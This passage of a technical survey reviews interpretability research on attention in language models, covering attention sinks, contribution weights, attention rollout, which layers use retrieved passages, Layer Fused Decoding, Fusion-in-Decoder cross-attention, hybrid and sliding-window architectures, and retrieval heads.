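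Setting the value vectors of the first group of sinks to zero changed little. But blocking attention to those sinks disrupted the model, presumably because the weight had to go to other patches. So a sink can be necessary even if it contributes almost nothing to the output. These tests used an image encoder, in which every patch can attend to every other, so the results may not hold for text decoders.

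Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles text, sound and video, and tested whether the model hallucinated sounds or images. Removing a head in layer 15 (about 54% of the model's depth) with a sink score of 0.76 improved the results on the two parts of the test by a combined 1.36%. Removing one in layer 24 (86%) with a score of 0.78 worsened them by 3.91%. These are among the largest changes they list, but they show that a head's attention to sinks is a poor guide to whether removing it will harm the model's results.

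### From weights to contributions

Attention weights leave out the size of the value vectors. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each weighted value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In the opening example, the lengths are 0.08 for the first token and 0.40 for the passage, so the passage now scores five times as high. But length alone doesn't show that the two push the output in opposite directions.

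Cunningham and Cirone's contribution weight includes direction as well. Let $\tilde v_j$ be the value vector at position $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix, and $o_i$ the head's output at position $i$. The contribution weight measures how much of the output's length in its own direction comes from each token:

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\tilde v_j, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\, A_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = A_{ij} \cdot \frac{\|\tilde v_j\|}{\|o_i\|} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

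The angle brackets denote the dot product. The three factors on the right are the attention weight, the length of the value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between those two vectors. The contributions sum to 1 because adding up the dot products gives $\langle o_i, o_i\rangle$, which is $\|o_i\|^2$.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Relative length | Cosine | Contribution |
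|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3125 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Paris passage | 0.2 | 2 | 6.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

A contribution can be negative or greater than 1, so it isn't a share in the usual sense. Suppose a head gives 0.4 of its attention to each of two passages, with values of 2 and −2, and 0.2 to a question token with a value of 1. The output is 0.2, and the contributions are 4, −4 and 1. A graph of the passages' combined contribution would show zero, although removing either passage would change the output a lot. Cunningham and Cirone therefore rank tokens by the absolute values of their contributions. They also replace the head's output in the formula with the whole layer's output, so that a head that adds little to the layer cannot give any token a large contribution.

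To test the measure, they set the value vectors of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring tokens in each layer to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, with texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. If the measure is good, perplexity should rise a lot when the highest-scoring tokens are zeroed and only a little when the lowest-scoring ones are.

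Contribution weights did best on both tests in all four models. Raw attention generally did worst, and measures that included length but not direction came in between. On FineWeb-Edu, attention in DeepSeek-7B briefly departed from this order. In further tests with Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also made it possible to remove more tokens before accuracy fell on question-answering tasks.

In their main tests, Cunningham and Cirone left sinks in place, identifying them by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the special token at the start of the text. When they allowed sinks to be removed, ranking by attention put the sinks first and the models collapsed immediately. Leaving sinks in place gives a fairer test of attention weights, but the test then covers only the other tokens.

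They also measured how well the factors predict a token's contribution in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) on FineWeb-Edu.

| Factors multiplied together | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Attention weight and relative length | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight and cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative length and cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

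For later tokens, such as those in a retrieved passage, attention explains less than half of the variance in contribution, and adding direction explains more of the rest than adding length does. For the first token, attention explains almost none of the variance. The evidence that contribution is the right measure comes from the removal tests, not from these figures, because the three factors together give the contribution exactly.

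Including direction can make the first token look more or less important. In the 1B Llama model, its share is 63.2% by attention alone, 14.7% when length is included, and 24.3% when direction is also included. In the 8B model, the shares are 70.8%, 15.9% and 14.2%. The paper gives the same three figures for the 3B model as for the 8B model, so one of these rows may be an error.

Sinks also distort measures of sparsity (concentration on few tokens). In the 8B model, the average entropy of attention is 1.21 with the first token included, equivalent to an even spread over about 3 tokens. Excluding the first token raises it to 2.61, or about 14 tokens. The average entropy of contributions, also excluding the first token, is 2.27, or about 10 tokens.

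A contribution weight describes one layer's output, which later layers may amplify, cancel or leave unused. Relevance propagation, a method used to find retrieval heads, extends the calculation to the answer.

### Mixing across layers

Even a token with a large contribution may not be the original source of the information. By the middle layers, the full stop at the end of the Paris passage may hold information from the whole sentence. If the last prompt token attends to it, a heatmap will highlight the full stop, although the information came from "Paris". Another full stop might receive the same weight because it is a sink. Attention weights alone cannot distinguish the two, but the length of the value vector may help.

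Mixing can also put information from one passage into the representations of another. Tokens in the St. Louis passage can attend to the Paris passage before it, so a later token that attends to the St. Louis passage may receive information about Paris.

Attention rollout tries to trace these indirect routes. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). A common version, which *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes, averages the heads in each layer and gives half the weight to the residual connection, which carries each token's existing vector forward. It then multiplies the layers' matrices:

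$$\hat A^\ell = \tfrac12 \bar A^\ell + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R = \hat A^L \hat A^{L-1} \cdots \hat A^1$$

Here $\bar A^\ell$ is the average attention matrix at layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which connects each token only to itself. The entry $R_{ij}$ estimates how much of the final vector at position $i$ came from input token $j$. *GMAR* (2025) writes the formula without the halves, which multiplies every score by the same number and so leaves their order unchanged.

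Suppose a two-layer model reads three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and a final token. In layer 1, the full stop puts 0.8 of its attention on "Paris" and 0.2 on itself, while the final token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final token puts 0.1 on "Paris", 0.7 on the full stop and 0.2 on itself. Rollout attributes half of each token's vector to the residual connection, so the layer 2 weights become 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. The same halving in layer 1 means that 0.4 of the full stop's vector comes from "Paris". The rollout score for "Paris" is therefore 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.19. Of this, 0.14 came through the full stop, which the layer 2 weights alone would not show.

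*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) points out that attention rollout assumes tokens combine in proportion to their attention weights. Rollout therefore ignores the length and direction of the value vectors and everything the feed-forward networks do. It also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, although some layers change the residual stream far more than others. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly describes its results as properties of the rollout calculation rather than measurements of how the model's hidden vectors change.

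Sinks make the problem much worse. If every later token gives the first token 0.7 of its attention, each layer leaves 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 of the rollout score on the other tokens. After 32 layers, about one millionth of the score is left for the passages and the question together. Rollout then assigns almost all of the score to the first token, which may contribute very little.

Rollout also doesn't depend on which answer is being explained. For the same attention matrices, it gives the same scores whether the model answers "Paris" or "Athens".

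*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to generative models and compared it with its own method, which alters attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. On SQuAD, where the answer to each question is in a passage, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1 and AtMan's was 73.7. On images, rollout scored 43.6 and AtMan 65.5. Rollout also wrongly highlighted the last two patches, perhaps because tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Abnar and Zuidema had designed rollout for encoder models that classify their input, so applying it to generative models was a demanding test.

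"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow from each input token. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. For a 320-token prompt and 32 layers, attention flow takes about 3 million times as much computation as rollout, by the paper's formulas.

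### Sinks among image tokens

Image tokens can also become sinks. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, noticed that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept attending to the same few patches, mostly in the background, whichever word it was processing. These patches had very large values in the same dimensions as the language model's first token. For the Llama-2 model inside LLaVA, the dimensions are 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues label a token $x$ a sink if:

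$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\, 2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}} \ge 20$$

Here $D$ is the number of dimensions in the vector, 4,096. A token reaches the threshold if either of the two dimensions accounts for at least 9.8% of the vector's squared length.

Blocking attention from the text to these patches had little effect on the model's performance, but blocking the same number of random patches reduced it significantly. The sinks' weighted value vectors were also much shorter than those of other image tokens. Most of the attention to the sinks therefore conveyed little about the image.

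Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens, in only the heads that focused most on the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, a test of questions about images, and from 31.1 to 33.7 on MM-Vet, which covers a wider range of skills. Its VQAv2 score barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6. When they changed every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers, possibly because the procedure also takes attention from text sinks.

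Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, moved attention from image sinks alone in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention to the object in question rose by a factor of up to 2.6 in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both, so more attention to the right part of an image does not necessarily produce better answers.

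In ten models, Zhang and colleagues found that the clearest sign of an image sink was the direction of its key. Compared with the average image key, it pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the main text sink. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches received 91% to 97% of the attention within the image. When they removed the sinks' shared direction, most of the freed attention went to the text sink rather than to the rest of the image.

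In the four models with strong image sinks and full attention in every layer, the sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image at the layer where they were strongest. They supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output, and removing them changed accuracy by at most three percentage points.

Google's Gemma-4 was an exception. Most of its layers are local, so they often can't attend to the text sink. In these layers, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and supplied most of the output. The same attention pattern can therefore matter in one model and have almost no effect in another.

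Kang and colleagues' test for attention sinks doesn't work on every model either. When Yoo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Omni, it labelled most tokens in the deeper layers as sinks. In one case, these included the patches showing a helicopter that the question asked about, so discarding the sinks before drawing a heatmap would have removed them.

The vision encoder has its own sinks, which are different tokens from the language model's. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) identified three to five patches per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B whose vectors were unusually long in the encoder. Inside the language model, these patches had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, so a test based on dimensions 1415 and 2533 would not detect them. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also found two separate groups of sinks. The language model's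 image sinks became nearly parallel to its first token after the second feed-forward network, about 6% of the way through the model, but the encoder's sinks did not.

The two papers disagree about what the encoder's sinks do. Luo and colleagues found that each sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token. When they converted the sinks into words, the words often named the main object, such as a cat. The model did well on questions about a simple scene as a whole when it used only these tokens, but removing them helped it with questions about fine detail.

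Fan and colleagues report that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks, and that these sinks are nearly identical across images, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. The sinks could still carry useful content, because two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 can differ by about 14% of their length. Luo and colleagues set the cut-off for the length of a sink's vector at 100, while Fan and colleagues set it at 75, so the two papers may not be studying exactly the same tokens.

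Fan and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from removing the encoder's sinks. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score went from 52.7 to 52.8, and no task group's score fell by more than 0.2 points. The model evidently performs about as well without these tokens, but they may still carry image information that other tokens also hold.

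## Which layers draw on retrieved text

Sun and colleagues ran their two tests on Llama-2-7B to find which layers use a retrieved passage. One test compares each layer's output with and without the answer in the prompt. The other masks the answer inside the softmax, so its result largely tracks the attention mass on those words. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and each had a document that contained the answer.

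Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, numbered here from 1. In layers 1 to 14 (the first 44% of the model), deleting the answer had little effect on the outputs, and masking it had little effect on attention. From layer 15 to layer 26 (47% to 81% of the depth), the outputs with and without the answer became steadily less similar. The attention measure peaked at layer 21 (66%). From layer 27 on, the outputs became more similar again, by up to 0.1 in cosine similarity, and the attention measure fell by up to 0.06 from its peak. If every head attended alike, that fall would mean the answer span lost at most 16 percentage points of attention mass.

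Three other models followed a similar course, both on Natural Questions and on HotPotQA.

| Model | Layers | Little change | Most change | Partial return | Attention peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–26 | 27–32 | 21 (66%) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1–14 | 15–29 | 30–32 | 20 (63%) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 30 | 1–16 | 17–27 | 28–30 | 20 (67%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1–19 | 20–33 | 34–36 | 24 (67%) |

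Sun and colleagues conclude that early layers process nearby words, middle layers use evidence from the passage, and late layers shift back to using knowledge from training. Their conclusion is best supported for the middle layers, where both measures agree.

The deletion test can't show exactly which layers take the answer from the passage, because a change in one layer affects the layers after it. If layer 20 moves "Paris" to the last token, the feed-forward network in layer 21 receives a different vector and produces a different output, even if layer 21 takes nothing from the passage itself. The test shows by which layer the evidence has reached the last token, while the attention measure shows where that token attends to the evidence directly. Both measures cover only the last token, so they miss anything that early layers move from the passage to the question.

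The evidence about late layers is weaker. If the model learned the answer in training, both runs may end up predicting the same word from that stored knowledge. The runs may also become more alike because the last layers do some of the same work in both, such as choosing how to begin a sentence. Passages that contradict the model's training, like the one describing Mike Tyson as a firefighter, would make these explanations easier to tell apart.

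### Adding a middle layer to the output

Sun and colleagues used their results to develop Layer Fused Decoding (LFD), a method for generating answers. It combines the final layer's prediction with one from an earlier layer, in case the last layers have reduced the influence of the retrieved text.

To choose the earlier layer, they calculate an internal knowledge score. They take the vector that enters a layer's feed-forward network and the one that leaves it, and convert each into probabilities for the next word. For this they use the matrix $W$ that normally converts the last layer's output, a technique called the logit lens. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

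$$\mathrm{IKS}_\ell = \mathrm{JSD}\left(\mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell^{\text{in}}) \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell^{\text{out}})\right)$$

If the incoming vector gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Athens" 0.4, and the outgoing vector gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the score is about 0.148. LFD uses the layer with the lowest score in the second half of the model, and considers only even-numbered layers to save time.

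The score is based on the idea that feed-forward networks hold much of a model's stored knowledge, so a large change suggests that this knowledge has altered the prediction. ReDeEP, a method for detecting unsupported answers, also connects late feed-forward layers with stored knowledge. But the score measures only how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction, whatever the reason. Because the divergence is symmetric, the score would also be 0.148 if the network had moved the prediction from "Athens" to "Paris", in line with the passage.

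LFD then multiplies the probabilities from the chosen layer $i$ and the last layer $L$, and rescales the results so they sum to 1:

$$f(t) \propto p_i(t)\, p_L(t)$$

It also rules out any token that the chosen layer scores below a threshold. If the last layer gives "Athens" 0.5 and "Paris" 0.4, the model would normally answer "Athens". If the middle layer gives them 0.2 and 0.6, multiplying the two layers' scores gives 0.10 for "Athens" and 0.24 for "Paris", so the answer becomes "Paris".

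LFD was more accurate than ordinary decoding in all 16 combinations of four models and four question sets. Every prompt included the documents needed for the answer. The gains ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B on RGB, a test of retrieval-augmented models, to 16.8 points for DeepSeek-7B on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. LFD took 24% longer to generate each token. The table gives accuracy on HotPotQA in per cent.

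| Model | Ordinary decoding | LFD | LFD with a random layer | 12 irrelevant documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 42.4 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 60.8 | 60.1 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 38.8 | 45.3 | 37.6 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 70.2 | 69.7 | 65.7 |

For Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, a randomly chosen layer gave most of the improvement. Much of their gain may therefore come from combining two predictions rather than from finding a particular layer. The choice of layer mattered more for the other two models. Choosing a layer from the first half of Llama-2-7B lowered its HotPotQA accuracy to 41.0%, below ordinary decoding.

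When Sun and colleagues used the same layer for every question, the best layer for Llama-2-7B was between 24 and 26 on Natural Questions (about 75% to 81% of the depth) and 22 on HotPotQA (69%). These layers come just after the attention peak at layer 21, as would be expected if attention first brings in the evidence and the next few layers turn it into a prediction.

One example from the LFD paper doesn't fit the idea that stored knowledge overrides the retrieved evidence. A document describes the Battle of San Jacinto, which "lasted just 18 minutes", and the question is which battle won Texans their independence. Llama-2-7B normally answers "18 minutes" but names the battle with LFD. The wrong answer also came from the document, so the model had used the evidence but picked the wrong part of it.

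The study was prompted by an earlier finding that adding irrelevant documents to a prompt can improve the answers (last column of the table). In Llama-2-7B, deleting the answer changed the middle layers more when the prompt also contained irrelevant documents, especially when there were more than eight. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant documents make the model concentrate on the answer. With 12 of them, the model's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 57.5% to 63.8%, well above the 59.5% that LFD achieved. But adding 12 irrelevant documents cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA from 53.9% to 28.0%. The two models have nearly the same bands of layers, so the bands can't explain why irrelevant documents help one and harm the other.

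### Ranking the correct paragraph at each layer

Fu and colleagues looked for the layers whose attention best separates the correct paragraph from the others. They calculated the correct paragraph's rank at every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, using questions from MuSiQue. For each question, this dataset includes the smaller questions that lead to the answer and the paragraph needed for each one.

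Only some layers ranked the correct paragraphs highly, and most of these were in the second half of the model. Earlier layers did better on the paragraph for the first step, and later layers did better on paragraphs for steps that depended on it. Fu and colleagues smoothed the ranks by fitting a fourth-degree curve, which makes this trend easier to see.

One of their examples is "What was the population of Chicago when the Great Fire happened?" A model first needs the passage that dates the fire to 1871, then the one that gives the city's population in that year. If a middle layer adds "1871" to the vectors at the question tokens, a later layer can use it to find the population figure. The shift from earlier to later layers fits this account, but it would also appear if later paragraphs shared fewer words with the question and so needed more processing to recognise. Removing the first paragraph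 would help distinguish these explanations, because the second paragraph should become harder to find only if the model was working step by step.

Hoffer and colleagues tested their encoder-decoder model on two-step HotPotQA questions, removing one passage at a time from the input. Removing the passage that contained the answer lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.05 on average, making it about 420 times less likely. Removing the passage that linked the question to the answer passage lowered the log-probability by only 0.16, making the correct answer about 15% less likely. The model could usually find the answer without the linking passage. MuSiQue's questions are harder to answer by skipping a step, but even there, attention to both passages in order wouldn't prove that a model needed both.

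Fu and colleagues used the best layers to build a search tool, AttentionRetriever, which also compares sentence embeddings and looks up the people and places a text mentions. On six collections of questions about single documents, it averaged an F1 score of 0.547 with Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.409 for the best competing method. (F1 combines the share of needed paragraphs that a method finds with the share of its selections that are correct.) Removing attention lowered the average to 0.448, while removing embeddings lowered it only to 0.528, so the attention in these few layers contains useful information about relevance. On three collections that require searching across several documents, a conventional embedding model scored slightly higher than AttentionRetriever, with 0.646 against 0.622.

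**The needle test.** Language models often miss facts in the middle of a long prompt. To test whether attention heads miss them too, Fu and colleagues hid a sentence, the "needle", at different places in documents of about 100,000 tokens and counted the heads in Llama-3.2-3B that gave it their largest weight. The count did not drop when the needle was in the middle. The heads attended to the needle more reliably with Cascading KV Cache, a method that shortens the stored context, than with full attention.

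The result suggests that when a model overlooks a fact in the middle, the failure may occur after attention has found it. But this test measured only attention, so it doesn't show how often the model would have used the needle in an answer. A needle also stands out from the text around it more than ordinary evidence does. In AttentionRetriever, attention was more useful than embeddings on average, but less useful in the collection with the longest documents, which averaged about 106,000 words. AttentionRetriever scored 0.391 on that collection without embeddings and 0.424 without attention.

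### Cross-attention in Fusion-in-Decoder

Separate cross-attention divides attention among the passages alone, without including the decoder's own words, so the attention weights are a clearer measure of which passages the decoder selects.

In an early study, *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) scored passages by the attention they received in Fusion-in-Decoder. They averaged the first output token's pre-softmax attention scores over the passage's tokens and all the decoder's heads and layers. The model's exact-match accuracy was 48.2% with 100 retrieved passages, 46.8% with the ten that received the most attention, and 42.9% with the ten that the retriever ranked highest.

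Izacard and Grave then trained the retriever to imitate the attention scores. They started from an ordinary keyword search on Natural Questions, and after two rounds the share of questions with an answer in the top 20 passages rose from 59.3% to 80.4%. A third round brought no further improvement.

*Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) adjusts the score by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector. *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) applies the training method to models without an encoder, using self-attention from the output tokens. These scores average over all layers, so they can't show at which layer the decoder selects a passage.

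In *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering*, Akimoto, Takeoka and Oyamada (2024) measured cross-attention from the first decoder token in each of the decoder's 12 layers. In one test, three of 60 passages were relevant, so evenly spread attention would give those three 5% in total. The table shows their actual share in two models, one trained on prompts with three relevant passages out of ten and the other on prompts with one out of ten.

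| Layer (from 1) | Depth | Trained with 3 relevant in 10 | Trained with 1 relevant in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 6 | 50% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| 7 | 58% | 8.5% | 13.7% |
| 9 | 75% | 11.3% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 83% | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| 12 | 100% | 9.5% | 15.7% |

In the first half of the decoder, both models spread their attention almost evenly over relevant and irrelevant passages. The share of attention on relevant passages then rose, peaked at layer 9 and fell somewhat by the last layer. An easier test, with three relevant passages among ten, produced much the same pattern, with peaks at layers 9 and 10.

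The early layers may be so unselective because the decoder begins with only a start marker and receives the question through cross-attention, along with the passages. In a prompt-based model, the question is already in the decoder's sequence at the first layer, so the agreement with the results for Llama-2-7B is a little surprising. The cause may differ between the two designs.

Training nearly doubled the share at layer 9 without moving the peak. A model trained on poorer search results became more selective and coped better with such results. When one passage in ten was relevant, it answered 69.8% of questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for the model trained with three relevant passages. When three in ten were relevant, it scored 88.6% and the other model scored 93.0%. Akimoto and colleagues then changed how selective the cross-attention was without retraining the models, which made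 them better at handling search results unlike those in their training. This is evidence that the attention pattern affects the answers.

In removal tests on INTRA, the system from Hoffer and colleagues, taking away the top-ranked of 20 passages reduced the share of exactly correct answers by 7.2 percentage points. For passages ranked sixth to tenth, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Attention was useful for choosing a handful of passages, but the exact order among the highest-ranked ones meant little. When a question had two supporting passages and INTRA retrieved both, the one with the higher score mattered more to the answer in 47.3% of cases.

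A decoder also doesn't need cross-attention in every layer. *FiDO* (2022), a faster version of Fusion-in-Decoder, keeps it only in every sixth layer, which in a 24-layer decoder means layers 6, 12, 18 and 24. The paper reports a speed-up similar to that of an earlier method, without the earlier method's loss of quality. A model trained with this restriction can evidently get enough information from the passages in four layers.

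### Models in which only some layers can reach distant text

Many recent models limit attention in most of their layers to save memory and computation. Gemma-3, for example, uses sliding-window attention in its local layers, where a token can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens, so it can't attend directly to a passage outside that window.

Information could still travel further over several layers. With a window of $w$ tokens, each layer can carry it forward by at most $w-1$ positions, so $L$ layers can carry it at most $L(w-1)$ positions. For 32 layers with 128-token windows, the limit is 4,064 positions.

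In practice the relay works badly. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with windows of this size. On one version of the needle test, accuracy fell from 100% with about 500 tokens of text to 9.2% with about 4,000. With full attention, it was 100% at both lengths.

*INTRA* (2026), whose method is unrelated to Hoffer and colleagues' system of the same name, shows that four long-range layers can be enough to score well on needle tests. The paper gave 28 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B sliding windows and varied only the other four, training each version for the same amount. The average needle score, out of 1, was 0.028 when those four also had sliding windows, 1.000 when they had full attention, and 0.923 when they attended to selected blocks anywhere in the text.

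Widening the windows was a poor substitute. With windows of 4,096 tokens in all 32 layers, the model scored 1.000 on texts of that length but only 0.111 on texts of about 32,000 tokens, even though information passed from layer to layer could in theory have travelled about 131,000 tokens. The model therefore needed at least a few layers that could read the needle directly, or nearly so.

*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats the choice of which layers keep full attention as the central question in converting an existing model to hybrid attention, because replacing a critical layer can harm retrieval even if the number of full-attention layers stays the same.

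In *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a version of Llama-2-7B that processes a text in segments and can fetch information from distant segments only at layers 6, 8, 11 and 18, numbered from 0 (22%, 28%, 38% and 59% of the depth). This choice of layers seems to conflict with the results of Sun and colleagues, because three of the four are in the range where deleting the answer had little effect in the original Llama-2-7B.

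After further training, the model with a context of 80,000 tokens averaged 24.2 on LongBench-E, a set of long-text tasks, compared with 23.4 for full attention. On questions about several documents, it scored 8.6 against 5.9. The 32,000-token version did worse than full attention on such questions, scoring 4.1 against 6.1. All these question-answering scores are very low, so they are a poor measure of how well either model finds evidence. Because Shang and colleagues retrained the model to work with the restriction, their results suggest that a model can learn to fetch text in earlier layers, while Sun and colleagues measured where existing models already do so.

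### Hybrid models

Hybrid models replace most attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text. One kind is linear attention. In its simplest form, it adds each token's key and value to a matrix of fixed size, and later tokens read from that matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad z_t = S_t\, q_t$$

All three Olympic passages go into the same matrix $S_t$, and the model can't access the original tokens. There is also no softmax over those tokens, so a graph of attention weights by depth has values only at the remaining attention layers.

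Full-attention layers can be rare. According to *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B has one for every three linear-attention layers, and IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B has one for every nine layers of a related type, Mamba2. Google's RecurrentGemma-2B has one attention layer for every two recurrent layers, but its attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in two sizes of RecurrentGemma and in Jamba-Mini-1.6. Retrieval accuracy fell to 0% in all three models, and changing the prompt didn't help the other layers compensate. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads active, retrieval was still nearly perfect. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on self-attention.

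*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) shows that retrieval in the hybrid models it studied does not depend exclusively on the softmax layers. Removing the earliest linear-attention layer cut retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with every softmax layer intact. According to the paper, an early block of linear layers preserves each token's identity, and a later block builds the query that determines which entry the softmax layer fetches. In the Olympic example, the linear layers would prepare a query for the host of the 1900 Games, and the softmax layer would use it to find "Paris".

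Removing the first layer of a model can damage almost anything it does, so that damage alone is weak evidence that the layer has a special role in retrieval. But in ordinary transformers too, the layer that attends most to a passage may be the one that extracts information from it, while earlier layers determine which information it extracts.

The restricted layers also affect what the full-attention layers learn. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) trained models that mixed full attention with sliding windows of different sizes. With smaller windows, the full-attention layers began learning to retrieve distant text earlier in training. With windows of 2,048 tokens, fewer heads in those layers responded strongly to the needle. The paper attributes this to large windows already handling much of the text, so that training does less to develop long-range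 retrieval in the full-attention layers. Two hybrids with full attention at the same depths may therefore use those layers differently.

### How far the results agree

In measurements on existing models, attention consistently separates evidence from other text best in the second half of the network. Sun et al. and Akimoto et al. report peaks between 63% and 83% of the depth. The agreement is more convincing because the studies measured attention from different tokens: the last prompt token, the question tokens and the first decoder token.

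The studies agree less about the final layers. Attention to the evidence declined there in the models that Sun and colleagues studied. It also declined in Fusion-in-Decoder, though not to the level of the early layers. But Fu and colleagues cite a study by Xiaoju Ye and colleagues in which the last layer of Qwen-2 was good at locating relevant text. The residual stream may already contain the answer by the final layers, so a decline in attention doesn't mean the model has discarded the evidence.

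The sliding-window and hybrid experiments provide stronger causal evidence, because changing the layers changed whether the model could retrieve anything. But many of those models had extra training after the change, so the results show which layers are enough for a model that has adapted. To find the layers that an unchanged model needs, researchers would have to block its attention to the passage at one depth at a time and check the answer. The curves from Sun et al. and Fu et al. don't come from such a test, and they average over the heads in each layer, which can hide a few heads that do most of the retrieval.

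Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The largest one with a measured attention peak is Qwen3-8B, and the Fusion-in-Decoder study used T5-base, which has about 220 million parameters. Fu and colleagues stopped at 7 billion parameters because of limited hardware and warn that larger models could have different attention patterns. Even if the peak stays at about two-thirds of the depth, a model with 100 layers would have more than 30 layers after it, compared with 11 in Llama-2-7B.

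## The attention heads that fetch text from the context

Averaging attention across a layer's heads can hide the few that fetch most of the text. *AttnComp* (2025) examined each head separately in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, and found that some middle-layer heads in all three models gave noticeably more attention to relevant text.

Retrieval heads are attention heads that fetch needed information from the context. To find them, researchers score every head, remove the highest-scoring ones, and check whether the model can still find the information. They disagree mainly about what the score should measure.

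### Counting copied tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, score heads by how often they copy. Their procedure uses the needle test:

1. Hide a sentence, the needle, in a long text on other subjects, and ask a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a sunny day, as the best way to enjoy San Francisco.
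2. Let the model write its answer, always choosing the most likely next token.
3. At each step, find the token that receives the head's largest attention weight. If that token is in the needle and matches the token the model writes, the head has copied it.
4. Divide the number of needle tokens the head copied by the length of the needle.
5. Repeat with three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 positions in the text, which makes 600 tests, and average the results.
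6. Count the head as a retrieval head if its average is above 0.1.

If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied and $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle, the score for one test is:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The sentence "Paris hosted the 1900 Olympics" would make a bad needle, because the model could write "Paris" from memory. Wu and colleagues checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions without the text.

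The score counts only the largest attention weight at each step, which makes it vulnerable to attention sinks. A head that gives 0.50 to the first token and 0.45 to the right needle token gets no credit for that step, while a head that gives the needle token 0.05 and every other token less gets full credit.

Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Qwen families. In each model, about 3% to 6% of the heads scored above 0.1, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% of the heads never copied a needle token. Few heads therefore perform retrieval, at least in a test that requires only copying.

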